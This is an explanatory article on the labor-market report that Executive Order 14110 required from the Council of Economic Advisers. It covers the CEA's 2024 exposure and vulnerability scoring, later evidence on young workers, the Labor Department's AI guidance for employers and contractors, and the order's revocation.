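# Executive Order 14110's mandate for a Council of Economic Advisers report on AI's labor-market effects

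## What the order required of the CEA and which documents answered it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out his administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In it, he told the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) to report to him within 180 days on AI's effects on the labor market.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It rests on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the President, so it takes effect without a vote in Congress. A later President can revoke it the same way, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. An order binds officials who answer to the President, but it cannot appropriate money. Presidents usually end their orders with a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce them in court, so if an official submits a late or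 thin report, it is up to the President to demand a better one.

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counted 150 distinct requirements in it for their project *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The requirements range from safety tests and data on computing clusters to visas and patents. Section 6 is devoted to workers and puts into practice one of the order's eight guiding principles, that employers should not use AI in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality or "cause harmful labor-force disruptions".

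The first assignment in that section went to the CEA, a White House office that Congress created in the Employment Act of 1946 to give the President economic analysis. The CEA does not pay benefits, train workers or regulate employers, so other agencies or Congress would have to act on whatever it found about AI and jobs.

White House economists had studied the question before the order. In December 2016, the White House published a report, with contributions from the CEA, on how AI could raise productivity, shift demand toward technical skills and reduce openings for human labor (covered in C4ISRNET's *White House releases report on AI's potential economic impact*, 2016). In December 2022, the CEA and the European Commission published a 55-page study of AI and the workforce in the US and EU, with case studies of hiring and logistics. *Impact of AI on Future of Workforces in EU and US*, a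 notice on the American Economic Association's online forum, summarizes the study's concern that AI could automate "nonroutine" tasks and so expose large groups of workers whom earlier machines had mostly not affected.

### The text of section 6(a)(i)

A single sentence in Executive Order 14110 tells the CEA's chair to write a report on AI's "labor-market effects" and submit it to the President. The lead-in to section 6(a) gives the purpose, "To advance the Government's understanding of AI's implications for workers", and sets the deadline "within 180 days of the date of this order", which was 27 April 2024. The same deadline applied to a report by the Secretary of Labor on support for displaced workers.

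Beyond that, Biden left nearly everything to the CEA. He adopted a definition of "AI" from federal law that covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing its environment. That includes spam filters as well as chatbots. The order doesn't define "labor-market effects", so the CEA could have counted the jobs already lost, forecast wages two decades out, or looked at hours, hiring or bargaining power, using any data and method it liked. It didn't have to consult anyone in particular either, though the order made a general request that all agencies take outside views into account "as feasible".

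Other mandates in the order were much more specific than the CEA's. The order required the President's science advisers to submit "and make publicly available" a report on AI in research within the same 180 days, and the Secretary of Energy to issue "a public report" on AI and the electric grid. It set minimum contents for the Labor Secretary's report, including options for new legislation. The Commerce Secretary had to keep revising the technical thresholds at which AI companies report to the government. The Attorney General had to follow a report on AI in criminal justice with recommendations to the President where appropriate.

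Section 6(a)(i) has no similar clauses. It did not require the CEA to publish its report, update it or recommend anything, and it did not require anyone to respond to the findings. A five-page private memo delivered to Biden by 27 April 2024 would have satisfied its literal wording. The requirement was therefore easy to meet, and it was hard for anyone outside the White House to check whether the CEA had met it.

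### The March 2024 chapter and the July 2024 report

The CEA published two documents on the subject in 2024, one on each side of the deadline.

The earlier document is part of the Economic Report of the President, the CEA's best-known annual publication. The CEA, then chaired by Jared Bernstein, released the 2024 edition on 21 March, 37 days before the deadline. The release notice, *The 2024 Economic Report of the President* (2024), lists seven chapters, the last on AI.

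That chapter, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, covers much more than the labor-market effects Biden had asked about. The CEA first explains how AI systems work and what data they need, then discusses firms' incentives to adopt them and the likely effects on productivity. In the third part, it analyzes labor markets across earnings levels, demographic groups, industries and regions, combining occupations' exposure to AI with the complexity of their tasks. The fourth part covers law, competition and social policy. The CEA cites Executive Order 14110's definitions of AI in the opening pages, but a report unrelated to the order's mandate might cite them too.

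The order required the CEA to submit a report to the President, so publishing a chapter would not by itself have met the requirement. The Economic Report of the President combines a short report from the President to Congress with the CEA's own annual report, which the Employment Act requires the council to make to the President. The contents page of the *Economic Report of the President* (2025) shows this arrangement, with a letter of transmittal at the front of the CEA's part. The March 2024 chapter would therefore have gone to Biden as part of the annual report even without the mandate. Axios, in *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden*, reported that the CEA sent him the report on Wednesday, 20 March, the day before its public release.

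The later document is *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Recent questions tagged cea*, a listing on the economists' forum EconSpark, the CEA issued it on 10 July 2024, 74 days after the deadline. The report's data stamps of 8 May 2024 suggest that the CEA was still working on it when the deadline passed. In substance, the report fits the order better than the chapter does, because it is entirely about labor-market effects and the CEA states in the introduction that it developed a new method for analyzing them "as directed by Executive Order 14110".

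Taken alone, that phrase makes the July 2024 report look like the required one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin went further and incorrectly wrote that Biden had required the CEA "to develop an empirical model" of AI's impact on the labor market. Biden required a report but left the method open. The CEA's own wording is similarly loose, because it treats the method as what was directed.

In context, the phrase most naturally suggests that the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) regarded the work Biden had directed as already present in the March 2024 chapter of the Economic Report of the President, and the July 2024 report as an extension of it. In that part of the introduction, the CEA says that in the Economic Report it provided an economic framework, discussed how government might prepare, and "also developed" the new method. The next sentence introduces the July paper as a "companion report"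 for results that the annual volume had no room for, including breakdowns by age, geography and union status and more evidence on trends over time. For policy, the CEA refers readers to the March chapter because the new findings changed little there.

### The White House's claim and Stanford's check

On Monday 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline, the White House announced that federal agencies had "completed all of the 180-day actions in the E.O. on schedule". For workers, the announcement lists principles for employers, guidance for federal contractors and material on employment discrimination. It does not list a CEA labor report, although it does list the science advisers' report on AI in research.

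The White House fact sheet probably listed the CEA report in a table that is missing from the archived text, which breaks off just after introducing it. The table did exist, since the law firm Akin Gump pointed readers to it the same day in *White House Announces Key AI Actions After AI Executive Order* (2024). Stanford's researchers also recorded an entry from the fact sheet that does not appear in its main text, stating that the CEA had "Submitted a report to the President on AI's labor-market effects."

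The entry has neither a title nor a date for the report, but it is strong evidence that the July 2024 report was not the one the order required. If the CEA had met its obligation by 29 April, it cannot have done so with a paper it issued in July, unless Biden received an early draft.

The White House held to its position. On 26 July, sixteen days after the second document came out, it announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that agencies had completed every earlier task as well. Its anniversary statement of 30 October, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), put the total at more than one hundred actions, all on schedule, and again listed no CEA report among the achievements for workers. These are blanket claims by the office that gave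 the orders, and they add no evidence about any single task.

Stanford's tracker, built by HAI, the RegLab and the Center for Research on Foundation Models, tried to test such claims line by line. For each requirement, the researchers separately recorded whether the White House claimed it was done, what the responsible agency had announced, and what an outsider could confirm. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) sets out the rules. A requirement counts as "implemented" only if there is enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet, such as an official release or independent reporting. "In progress" covers work that is partial, ambiguous or ongoing. "Not verifiably implemented" means the researchers found no conclusive evidence, though the work may have been done. They accepted that agencies had good reason to keep some work private, such as security assessments.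 They were more critical when secrecy had no obvious purpose, as with a transportation working group for which they found no specific evidence beyond the White House's statement.

The White House counted 69 requirements due within 180 days as complete. Stanford HAI could confirm only 49 of them, or 71 percent.

Stanford HAI's tracker lists the CEA's report under section 6(a)(i), with a deadline of 27 April 2024, and marks it "implemented" in all three columns. The first column cites the White House's statement that a report was submitted. The other two cite the Economic Report of the President of 21 March and its chapter on AI, whose publication, the researchers concluded, "satisfies this requirement". The White House had also described the Labor Secretary's report, required by the same part of the order, as "submitted" to the President, but the researchers found no public evidence of it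 and marked it "not verifiably implemented".

Still, the researchers confirmed only that a public CEA report covering the subject existed before the deadline. For the CEA, they based the tracker's second and third columns on the same fact, the publication of the annual volume. They cite no statement in which the CEA presents the chapter as its answer to Biden's order. They last updated the tracker's statuses on 18 June 2024, three weeks before the July 2024 report appeared, so they did not have to decide which of the two documents answered the order.

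The CEA could therefore have sent Biden a separate, private report in April. The only evidence of one is the White House staff's line that the CEA "submitted" its report, which fits the March volume equally well. The staff wrote that the Energy Department "published" its report on the grid, but this difference in wording is weak evidence of a private CEA report. Biden had told the CEA to "submit" a report and the Energy Secretary to "issue a public report", and the staff may just have repeated his wording.

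It is unclear from the record which document was the required report. The March 2024 chapter is the more likely one, mainly because the CEA said in July that the chapter contained the directed work and because the White House was already treating the task as finished in April. The July 2024 report addresses Biden's question more fully, but if the chapter was the required report, the CEA had no obligation to write the later one.

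## How the CEA identified vulnerable workers, and what it found

The CEA tried to identify the workers AI might harm before any harm appeared in employment figures. In both 2024 documents, it scored each occupation on how central AI-exposed activities are to the job and how difficult those activities are. It called an occupation "potentially AI-vulnerable" if those activities were central and fairly easy.

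The difficulty score was the CEA's main addition to earlier research. It is based on the assumption that a firm will find a complex activity expensive to hand over to AI completely, and is therefore more likely to give workers AI as a tool. If the activity is simple, the CEA assumed, the firm is more likely to replace the worker. The CEA acknowledged some contrary evidence from call centers, where the least experienced and least skilled workers gained the most in productivity when they got access to AI.

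### How the scores work

The CEA took its data from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. O*NET rates 41 general work activities, such as "Processing Information" and "Handling and Moving Objects", for every occupation, based on job analysts and surveys of workers. One rating is the activity's importance to the job, from 1 to 5. Another is the level of difficulty or complexity the job requires, on a seven-point scale with examples as anchors. The CEA's March 2024 chapter illustrates this scale with the activity of evaluating whether something complies with the rules, where reviewing forms for completeness is a 1, assessing a complicated insurance claim is a 4 and ruling on a complicated court motion is a 6.

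To decide which activities AI could affect, the CEA used a list from Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023). Pew's analysts had used their collective judgment to sort the 41 activities into 16 with high exposure to AI, 16 with medium and nine with low. The CEA kept the 16 high-exposure activities and merged the other 25 into one group. The 16 include working with computers, documenting information and thinking creatively, but also operating vehicles and working directly with the public. The other 25 include caring for people and repairing equipment, but also giving advice and interpreting information for others, which many people now ask chatbots to do. The CEA's results therefore depend on a 2023 guess about what AI would be good at.

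The CEA then standardized the ratings, because some activities are important in almost every job and others in very few. For each activity, it subtracted the average rating across the workforce from the occupation's rating and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. The averages gave more weight to occupations in which people work more hours. The standardized rating, written *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which an occupation is above or below the average. The two scores for an occupation are:

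*AI exposure* = (sum of *z*(importance) over the 16 exposed activities ÷ 16) − (sum of *z*(importance) over the other 25 activities ÷ 25)

*AI-related job performance requirements* = sum of *z*(difficulty) over the 16 exposed activities ÷ 16

An exposure score of 0 means the two groups of activities are, on average, equally important to the job relative to their importance across the workforce. A performance-requirements score of 1 means the job's exposed activities are, on average, one standard deviation more difficult than they are across the workforce.

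The CEA counted an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure score was above the 75th percentile of occupations, the same cut-off Pew had used. For this percentile, the CEA gave each occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it. At the cut-off, exposed activities are about a quarter of a standard deviation more important than the rest. For performance requirements, the CEA set the cut-off at the median weighted by hours, so half of all working hours are in occupations below it.

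The table gives the CEA's scores for five occupations.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Performance requirements | Percentile of requirements | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and posting clerks | 0.71 | −0.98 | 9th | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
| Electrical engineers | 0.75 | 1.35 | 100th | Exposed, high requirements |
| Commercial and industrial designers | 0.71 | 0.02 | 49th | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
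| Title examiners, abstractors and searchers | 0.82 | 0.06 | 53rd | Exposed, high requirements |
| Writers and authors | −0.50 | −1.11 | 7th | Not highly exposed |

Billing clerks and electrical engineers are almost equally exposed to AI, but the CEA classed only the clerks as vulnerable. The clerks' exposed activities are much easier than average, while the engineers' are much harder, and the CEA intended its measure to make this distinction.

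The classification works less well near the cutoff. It counts industrial designers as vulnerable but not title examiners, who search property records, although their performance requirements differ by only 0.04 of a standard deviation. That gap is too small to justify treating them differently, and title examiners are more exposed. The CEA warned against relying on exact rankings because small changes in definition could alter them.

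The result for writers is harder to defend. The CEA ranked writers and authors 15th from the bottom for exposure, among dancers, bartenders and dishwashers, even though chatbots produce text. All 16 exposed activities count equally in the formula, so thinking creatively affects a writer's score no more than controlling machines or scheduling work. The difficulty ratings look odd too, with writers at the 7th percentile and dishwashers at the 40th. If writers had passed the exposure cut-off, the CEA would have classed them as vulnerable. The CEA noted in the same report that screenwriters had already won protections against AI in their union contract.

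### Which workers the CEA found vulnerable

The CEA estimated that about 20 percent of US employment was in highly exposed occupations and about 10 percent in potentially AI-vulnerable ones. Pew Research Center had also put about a fifth of workers in high-exposure jobs, which is unsurprising because both used the same list and cut-off.

The 20 percent figure depends largely on where the CEA drew the line between exposed and unexposed jobs. Exposure scores rise smoothly from one occupation to the next, so a different cut-off would have given a different share. The 10 percent figure is not a forecast of job losses. The CEA wrote that these workers would not "inevitably lose their jobs", because AI might take over some of their tasks and leave them to concentrate on others. It gave the example of a self-driving school bus that still needs an adult on board to watch the children.

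Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the totals. The CEA reran its earnings analysis with exposure cut-offs at the 50th and 90th percentiles and found a similar pattern. Its exposure scores also had a 0.95 correlation with Pew's and were positively correlated with all the other researchers' measures it examined. But none of those measures included difficulty, so the comparison supports the CEA's exposure score but provides little evidence about its vulnerability label.

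The March 2024 chapter has these shares for full-time, year-round workers:

| Group | Highly exposed | Potentially AI-vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| Black workers | 19% | 12% |
| Asian workers | 23% | 7% |
| Less than high school | 11% | 9% |
| High school graduates | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

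Taking difficulty into account changes the results most for education. College graduates are more exposed than people who stopped at high school, but less than half as likely to be in a vulnerable occupation. Asian workers are the most exposed racial group in the CEA's figures and the least vulnerable. Women are barely more exposed than men but noticeably more likely to be in vulnerable jobs, many of which are in office and administrative support.

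Exposure to AI is highest in the lower-middle part of the earnings range. When the CEA ranked occupations by average pay and divided them into ten groups, more than a third of workers in the third and fourth groups from the bottom were highly exposed. More than a quarter of workers in the top two groups were also highly exposed, but their exposed activities were usually difficult. The CEA concluded that income inequality could grow if AI replaces the lower-paid workers and helps the higher-paid ones.

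The July 2024 report added results by age and place. Exposure was lowest among workers under 25 and roughly flat after that, perhaps because many of the youngest workers held service jobs temporarily. Vulnerability rose with age. The CEA thought this might matter because older workers have less time to recover the cost of retraining, while the youngest can still change their plans.

The share of employment that was highly exposed varied little across the nine Census divisions, staying between 18.5 and 20.5 percent. Local areas differed more. Exposure was highest in the most densely populated areas, while vulnerable jobs were somewhat more common in rural ones. Only one area, in Manatee County, Florida, was among the top 25 for both. Aid directed at the most exposed areas would therefore go to parts of Silicon Valley, where workers' performance requirements are among the highest in the country.

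### Checks against past data

The CEA checked whether employment in the occupations it labeled potentially AI-vulnerable was already weak. For nearly two decades, employment in these occupations had grown more slowly than in exposed occupations with high requirements, and the gap had widened in the late 2010s.

The CEA also compared the job changes people made between 2022 and 2023 with those from 2015 to 2019. Workers had become slightly more likely to move into exposed jobs with high requirements and slightly less likely to move into vulnerable ones. These findings rely on survey respondents' descriptions of their own occupations, which are often inaccurate.

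Vulnerable jobs had also changed less. From 2007 to 2022, the difficulty of AI-exposed activities rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations across the economy, and about 80 percent of that increase came from changes within occupations. The difficulty of these activities hardly rose for the median worker in a vulnerable occupation. However, the difficulty of the other 25 activities rose by a similar amount across the economy, so the CEA doubted that AI was the cause.

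The CEA's most direct test for effects of recent AI compared industries. For each industry, the CEA took job growth in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and subtracted the average annual growth from 2007 to 2019. Growth had slowed slightly more in industries with more exposed workers, but exposure explained very little of the variation. The CEA thought it was probably too early in firms' adoption of AI for much of an effect.

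These checks are better evidence that the labeled jobs are under pressure from computers than that AI will harm them. A slowdown lasting two decades began long before ChatGPT. The CEA's performance-requirements score also correlates at 0.61 with an older measure of "abstract" work, which economists had used to identify the jobs that computers made more productive. The CEA acknowledged that it could not separate AI's effects from those of earlier computing.

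The CEA did not forecast total employment, because a method that scores existing tasks cannot predict new ones. It cited an estimate that roughly 60 percent of work is done in job titles that did not exist in 1940. It also did not say when the effects would come. It expected to revise the framework as data arrived and wrote that its predictions "may well be proven wrong".

### Later evidence on young workers and difficult jobs

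The best-known later evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups based on ratings of how much large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could speed up or take over each occupation's tasks.

They found no widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable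 gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

This finding is compatible with the CEA's results by age because the two teams measured different things. The CEA counted how many people of each age worked in exposed occupations, while the Stanford researchers tracked young people's employment in those occupations. Even if relatively few workers under 25 have exposed jobs, those jobs may be disappearing fastest for them. The CEA's method could not have detected this, because it treats everyone in an occupation as equally vulnerable, whether they are 23 or 55. Still, the CEA's age results now look misleading as a guide to policy. They would have directed help toward older workers, while the clearest sign of trouble in the payroll data is among people starting their careers.

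The payroll study gives some support to the CEA's idea that exposure alone does not identify who is at risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with the chatbot Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, but the second showed no similar pattern.

It is less clear whether difficulty is a good way to make that distinction. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared national household survey data from the winter of 2022–23 with data from two years later. Occupations whose exposure to AI had risen more tended to lose employment, and the losses were larger in jobs that relied heavily on complex reasoning and problem-solving, which the CEA had expected to be safer. Other results fit the CEA's predictions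 better. The link between rising exposure and employment loss was stronger for people under 30 and over 50, and graduates had smaller losses. Because the survey's samples for individual occupations are small, the finding about complex jobs is a reason to doubt the CEA's assumption about difficulty but not enough to reject it.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused any of these changes, and one objection is about timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in the most exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then stabilized. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviewed this paper and other research, including a study in which Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations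 also began to fall before ChatGPT and argued that rising interest rates fit the timing better.

The Stanford researchers accept that exposed occupations were already on a different path because they had boomed during the pandemic. By their estimate, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed since the peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 came later and took young workers' relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates made almost no difference. The unemployment records are also a poor test of a hiring slowdown, since a graduate who never finds a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance.

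Education is a bigger problem for the Stanford result. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In another sample of firms, it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Researchers can't tell from the payroll data which estimate is more accurate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, but the smaller gap is closer to the truth if graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

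The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. A change in the Census Bureau's population weights during the period may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19 percent shortfall is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

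Brookings, which had the 2025 version of the Stanford paper, judged the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The 2026 revision strengthens the case for a lasting change among young workers in exposed jobs, because the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. It does not prove that AI is responsible, and the revision does not claim to. It also does not directly test the CEA's 10 percent estimate, since none of these researchers sorted occupations by the CEA's combination of exposure and difficulty.

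## What the Labor Department was told to do, and what it delivered

While the CEA studied which workers AI might harm, the Labor Department had to work out how to help them. In Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Labor Secretary four tasks concerning AI's effects on workers and a separate one on immigration rules. Julie Su was acting secretary at the time.

| Section | Task | Deadline | Result |
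|---|---|---|---|
| 6(a)(ii) | Report to the President on help for displaced workers | 27 April 2024 | Submitted, according to the White House; no known public copy |
| 6(b)(i) | Principles and best practices for employers | 27 April 2024 | Principles on 16 May 2024, best practices on 16 October 2024 |
| 6(b)(iii) | Guidance on paying for all hours worked | None | 29 April 2024 |
| 7.3(a) | Guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI | 29 October 2024 | 29 April 2024 |

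### The displacement-support report

Section 6(a)(ii) required the Labor Secretary to report on how well federal agencies could help people who lost their jobs to AI or other new technology. She had to assess how current and former federal programs could respond to job losses from AI. These included unemployment insurance and the programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training. The report also had to identify options for strengthening that support, including new legislation, and for expanding training that leads to AI-related work. She had to consult the Secretaries of Commerce and Education on the training options.

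These programs may not suit the way AI affects jobs. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) that the act's National Dislocated Worker Grants have historically gone to areas hit by a specific event, such as a mass layoff. If AI eliminates a few jobs at each of many firms, or firms hire fewer graduates, no such event occurs.

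The Labor Department publicly addressed this problem in June 2026, more than two years after the displacement-support report was due. It announced a round of these grants open to any area, with AI-driven economic change as the qualifying event. Participants do not have to show that they lost their jobs because of AI, so nobody has to decide which layoffs AI caused.

Su's department may have raised the same problem with Biden in 2024, but its report on support for displaced workers does not appear to have been published. The only direct evidence of the report is an entry in the White House's table of completed actions, which Stanford HAI could not confirm from any other source. According to the entry, the department "submitted a report to the President evaluating policy options" for these workers, including assessments of current and former programs.

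Later sources add little about this report. The White House's October 2024 anniversary list of achievements includes the department's principles and guidance but not the report. A 2026 Congressional Research Service note that discusses some of the same programs does not mention it either, but this omission is weak evidence because the note is short and mostly covers recent grants and guidance.

The department probably sent Biden a report that the White House kept private. Biden told Su to "submit" the report to him but to "publish" the principles and the hiring guidance, so a confidential report would have met the requirement. The White House's entry also describes contents that closely match what the order required. Without a copy, outsiders cannot tell how good the report was or whether it proposed any legislation.

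### Principles and best practices for employers

Under section 6(b)(i), the Labor Secretary had to "develop and publish" principles and best practices, including "specific steps for employers to take". The principles and practices had to cover job displacement and career opportunities, labor standards and job quality, and employers' collection and use of data about workers. She was to consult other agencies and outside groups, including unions and workers, as she saw fit.

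The department missed this deadline. On 29 April 2024, the White House announced that agencies had "developed" the principles and practices, but the order also required the department to publish them. The department published the principles on 16 May, 19 days late, according to the National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?*. The best practices, which contain most of the concrete steps, followed on 16 October, 172 days late. The department presented them in *Department of Labor releases AI Best Practices roadmap for developers, employers* as a guide to carrying out the principles.

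Stanford's researchers marked the task as implemented, but they seem to have credited the wrong document. They cited the department's guide for federal contractors, which was written for section 7.3(a), and said it did not mention job displacement. The department had published the principles a month before the researchers' last update.

The combined document, the US Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, has eight principles. The first, which the department called its "North Star", is that workers and their representatives should have "genuine input" into how employers design, test and use AI. The other seven cover ethical development, human oversight, transparency, labor rights, job quality, support for workers whose jobs AI affects, and worker data.

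Among its best practices, the department advised employers not to rely solely on AI to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and to let workers appeal such decisions to a person. It also advised them to have their systems independently audited, report the results publicly and limit electronic monitoring to the least invasive means that serves a defined business purpose. The department was more cautious about pay, writing that employers who profit from AI "can consider" sharing the gains through higher wages or shorter hours.

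The Labor Department's advice on displacement is brief. It said employers should train workers to use AI before their jobs are at risk, move displaced workers to other jobs in the organization "whenever feasible", and work with state and local training programs. It did not suggest how much notice employers should give before a layoff or what they should pay workers they cannot place elsewhere.

All of this was voluntary. The department said an employer could sign up to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. Section 6(b)(ii) directed other agencies to consider encouraging adoption of the practices through their own programs. In April 2024, the White House announced that agencies were starting to make the practices a requirement for employers receiving federal funds, where the law allowed. The White House's anniversary list of achievements for workers, published six months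 later, included no such requirement.

### Guidance on pay and hiring

The other two documents explain how existing laws apply to AI. The department could enforce those laws, which made the documents more useful to workers in that respect than the principles.

Section 6(b)(iii) called for guidance making clear that employers who use AI to monitor or assist employees must still pay them for all the hours they work. The main law on this is the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules. Jessica Looman, head of the department's Wage and Hour Division, issued the guidance on 29 April 2024 as a memo to the division's field managers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (2024), she described several ways in which software could lead an employer to underpay people:

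- Monitoring software may count someone as idle because they are not typing, but employers owe wages for working time regardless of productivity.
- Timekeeping software may deduct a 30-minute lunch break that a busy employee skipped.
- Hotel software may assign rooms to housekeepers as guests leave. If a housekeeper has to stay nearby for the next assignment, the wait generally counts as work.
- Location tracking may clock construction workers in when they reach the site, missing time they spent collecting tools for the employer.

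Looman also covered software that changes pay rates during the day. Employers normally calculate overtime from the "regular rate", which is the week's total pay divided by the hours worked. Suppose an employee earns $1,000 at varying rates over a 50-hour week. The regular rate is $20 an hour, and the employer owes an extra $10, half the regular rate, for each of the ten hours beyond 40. The employee should receive $1,100, however often the software changed the rate.

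The guidance on hiring came from the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the part of the department that checked federal contractors for discrimination. Section 7.3(a) allowed a year, but OFCCP finished in half that time. The law firm K&L Gates, in *OFCCP Guidance Expands Federal Scrutiny of Artificial Intelligence Use by Employers* (2024), dates the guide to 29 April 2024 and describes it as nonbinding. However, the anti-discrimination rules it explains were binding on contractors.

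OFCCP's *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors* covers promotion, dismissal and pay as well as hiring. Its most concrete requirement concerns "adverse impact", which occurs when a selection method disproportionately harms a protected group. Under long-standing federal guidelines, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if a résumé filter accepts 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's. The contractor must then validate the filter under those guidelines, including by analyzing whether its criteria relate to the job, and explore less discriminatory alternatives.

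OFCCP gave the example of a filter that rejects people with gaps in their employment history, which could screen out women who took time off to have a child. OFCCP did not certify any products as compliant, and a contractor cannot avoid liability by blaming the company that sold it the software. The contractor must be able to give investigators information about the tool's effects and validity. The guide also recommends, but does not require, a long list of "promising practices", such as telling applicants in advance that AI will evaluate them.

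### How Labor's work fitted with the CEA's

Biden divided the work sensibly. The CEA would describe AI's effects on workers, the displacement-support report would assess the help available to those who lost their jobs, and the principles would guide employers in avoiding harm. The CEA made a similar distinction when it wrote that identifying vulnerable workers in advance could help the government target its support.

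The Labor Secretary's report and the CEA's were both due on 27 April 2024, which made it harder to plan support using the CEA's findings about who was likely to need it. Section 6 did not require either office to consult the other or use its results. Su's staff could still have drawn on the CEA's March 2024 chapter, published five weeks before the deadline, but whether they did is unknown.

The CEA relied on the Labor Department's O*NET database for its exposure and difficulty scores. It also pointed to the department's principles as a way to deal with a harm that the CEA's measure left out.

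That harm was worse working conditions. The Council of Economic Advisers explained in its July 2024 report that AI could make a job worse whether it replaced some of the worker's tasks or helped with them. The "potentially AI-vulnerable" label does not predict this risk, though high exposure might. An electrical engineer, for instance, is not labeled vulnerable, but her employer could still use AI to track her activity or make her schedule less predictable.

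The CEA wrote that employers could help minimize such harms by adopting principles like the Labor Department's. This is a weak safeguard for the roughly 10 percent of workers whom the CEA classed as highly exposed but not vulnerable. Existing law protected them against unpaid hours and discrimination, but much of their other protection depended on employers following voluntary advice.

### The American Enterprise Institute's objection

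Four days after Biden signed the order, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, wrote in *The Biden AI Executive Order* (2023) that the order gave the Labor Secretary 180 days to produce a public report on "job-displacement risks and career opportunities related to AI". AEI argued that the government did not have the data to predict AI's effects on jobs, and called the country's labor-market information system "hopelessly unprepared" for the task.

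AEI pointed out that researchers' forecasts had varied widely for 15 years, with some predicting tens of millions of lost jobs and others expecting growth elsewhere to offset them. It also thought AI was changing too fast for existing methods of studying it. AEI favored regional studies because national figures could hide important local differences. It drew on proposals by the economist Julia Lane to involve public universities in workforce planning.

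AEI misread the order. The words it quoted come from section 6(b)(i)(A), which lists topics for the employer principles. The department did not need a forecast to advise employers to retrain displaced workers, and it did not necessarily need one for the displacement-support report either. Officials can tell from the eligibility rules whether unemployment insurance would cover a clerk who loses her job to AI, although they would need to estimate how many people might claim before they could estimate the cost of a new program.

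The objection applies better to the CEA's report, and the CEA conceded much of it. The CEA wrote that even years later, economists often cannot measure who is using a new technology or separate its effects from those of other changes happening at the same time. O*NET's importance ratings are averages, with no detailed information on how much the answers varied, so the CEA could not tell from them whether billing clerks at different firms do much the same work or very different work.

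The CEA's results also support AEI's point about local differences, since exposure varied more between local areas than between the large Census divisions. But AEI's criticism of job-loss forecasts does not undermine the CEA's main findings, because the CEA used the data to compare occupations and groups of workers, not to predict how many jobs AI would eliminate.

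## What happened after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2, item (ggg), of *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. Trump gave no reason specific to AI.

The revocation cancelled the order's instructions, but anything agencies had already published stayed in place until someone withdrew it. Trump therefore told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, both White House offices, to review all agency actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

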